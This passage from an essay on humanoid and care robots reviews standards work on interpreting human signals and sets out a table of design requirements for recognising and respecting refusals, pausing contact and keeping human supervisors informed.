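Physical contact can be safe and still be unwanted. The HRI4Humanoids project is probably the closest thing to a standard on interpreting people. Its survey of experts, *Towards Standards for Human-Robot Interaction for Humanoid Robots*, lists planned work on gesture, tone of voice, timing, touch, gaze, pointing and distance. The group aims to develop shared terms and technical specifications for robot behaviour in each area. Shared terms would help, but a standard that assigned one meaning to each gesture would have the same flaws as the lookup table.

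Prather and Keller report that people in some cultures may expect a robot to ask before touching them or to apologise afterwards, and that general-purpose humanoids must take such norms into account. Their evidence comes from 50 survey responses and 12 interviews in the United States, so it can't establish what those norms are elsewhere. The interviewees also wanted robots to read fear, pain and confusion from tiny facial expressions, but research on faces gives little reason to expect that robots can do this.

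IEEE's *Recommended Practice for Safety and Trust in Relationships in Human-Robot Interaction*, a project approved in June 2026, covers home and care robots. It lists risks including emotional dependency and confusion between robots and human caregivers, but not misread refusals. China has proposed formulating at least 100 key standards for humanoid robots by 2028, including some on safety and ethics, according to Xinhua's *China proposes formulating at least 100 key standards for humanoid robots* (2026). For now, a manufacturer that wants its robot to recognise refusals will have to set most of its own requirements.

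### Requirements for an assistant that acts on inferred intent

The requirements below apply to any embodied assistant that touches people or handles their belongings. Each one answers a particular failure.

| Requirement | Failure it answers |
|---|---|
| Process sound and moving images, including the seconds before a reply | A transcript loses a head shake, a sharp breath or a reluctant tone |
| Ask each user to show how they say yes, no and stop, and keep some doubt about what their signals mean | The robot applies its designers' conventions and grows surer with every misread refusal |
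| Set the threshold for acting according to the harm a mistake would do | A single confidence level treats shaving a beard like moving a carton |
| Ask questions that "yes" can't answer, and don't just repeat them | The robot mistakes an automatic yes for permission |
| Treat permission as covering one act, and keep checking for withdrawal | A yes to washing leads to a haircut, or a yes to the first spoonful covers the thirtieth |
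| Pause contact at any possible refusal, using a fast detector | The robot keeps touching someone while a slow model interprets the objection |
| Provide a stop control that the user can reach and the robot doesn't have to interpret | The user's gestures are missing from the robot's model |
| Plan a safe way to stop before starting each task | The robot drops or traps someone in the middle of a lift |
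| Check for pain separately, and tell a carer about repeated refusals of food, water or medicine | Respect for refusals turns into neglect |
| Give human supervisors the recording and enough time to judge it | A supervisor approves the robot's mistake |
| Log what the person did separately from what the robot concluded | Nobody can find out later why the robot recorded a yes |
| Test missed refusals in each community and publish the worst result | A 95% average hides a group that the robot ignores |
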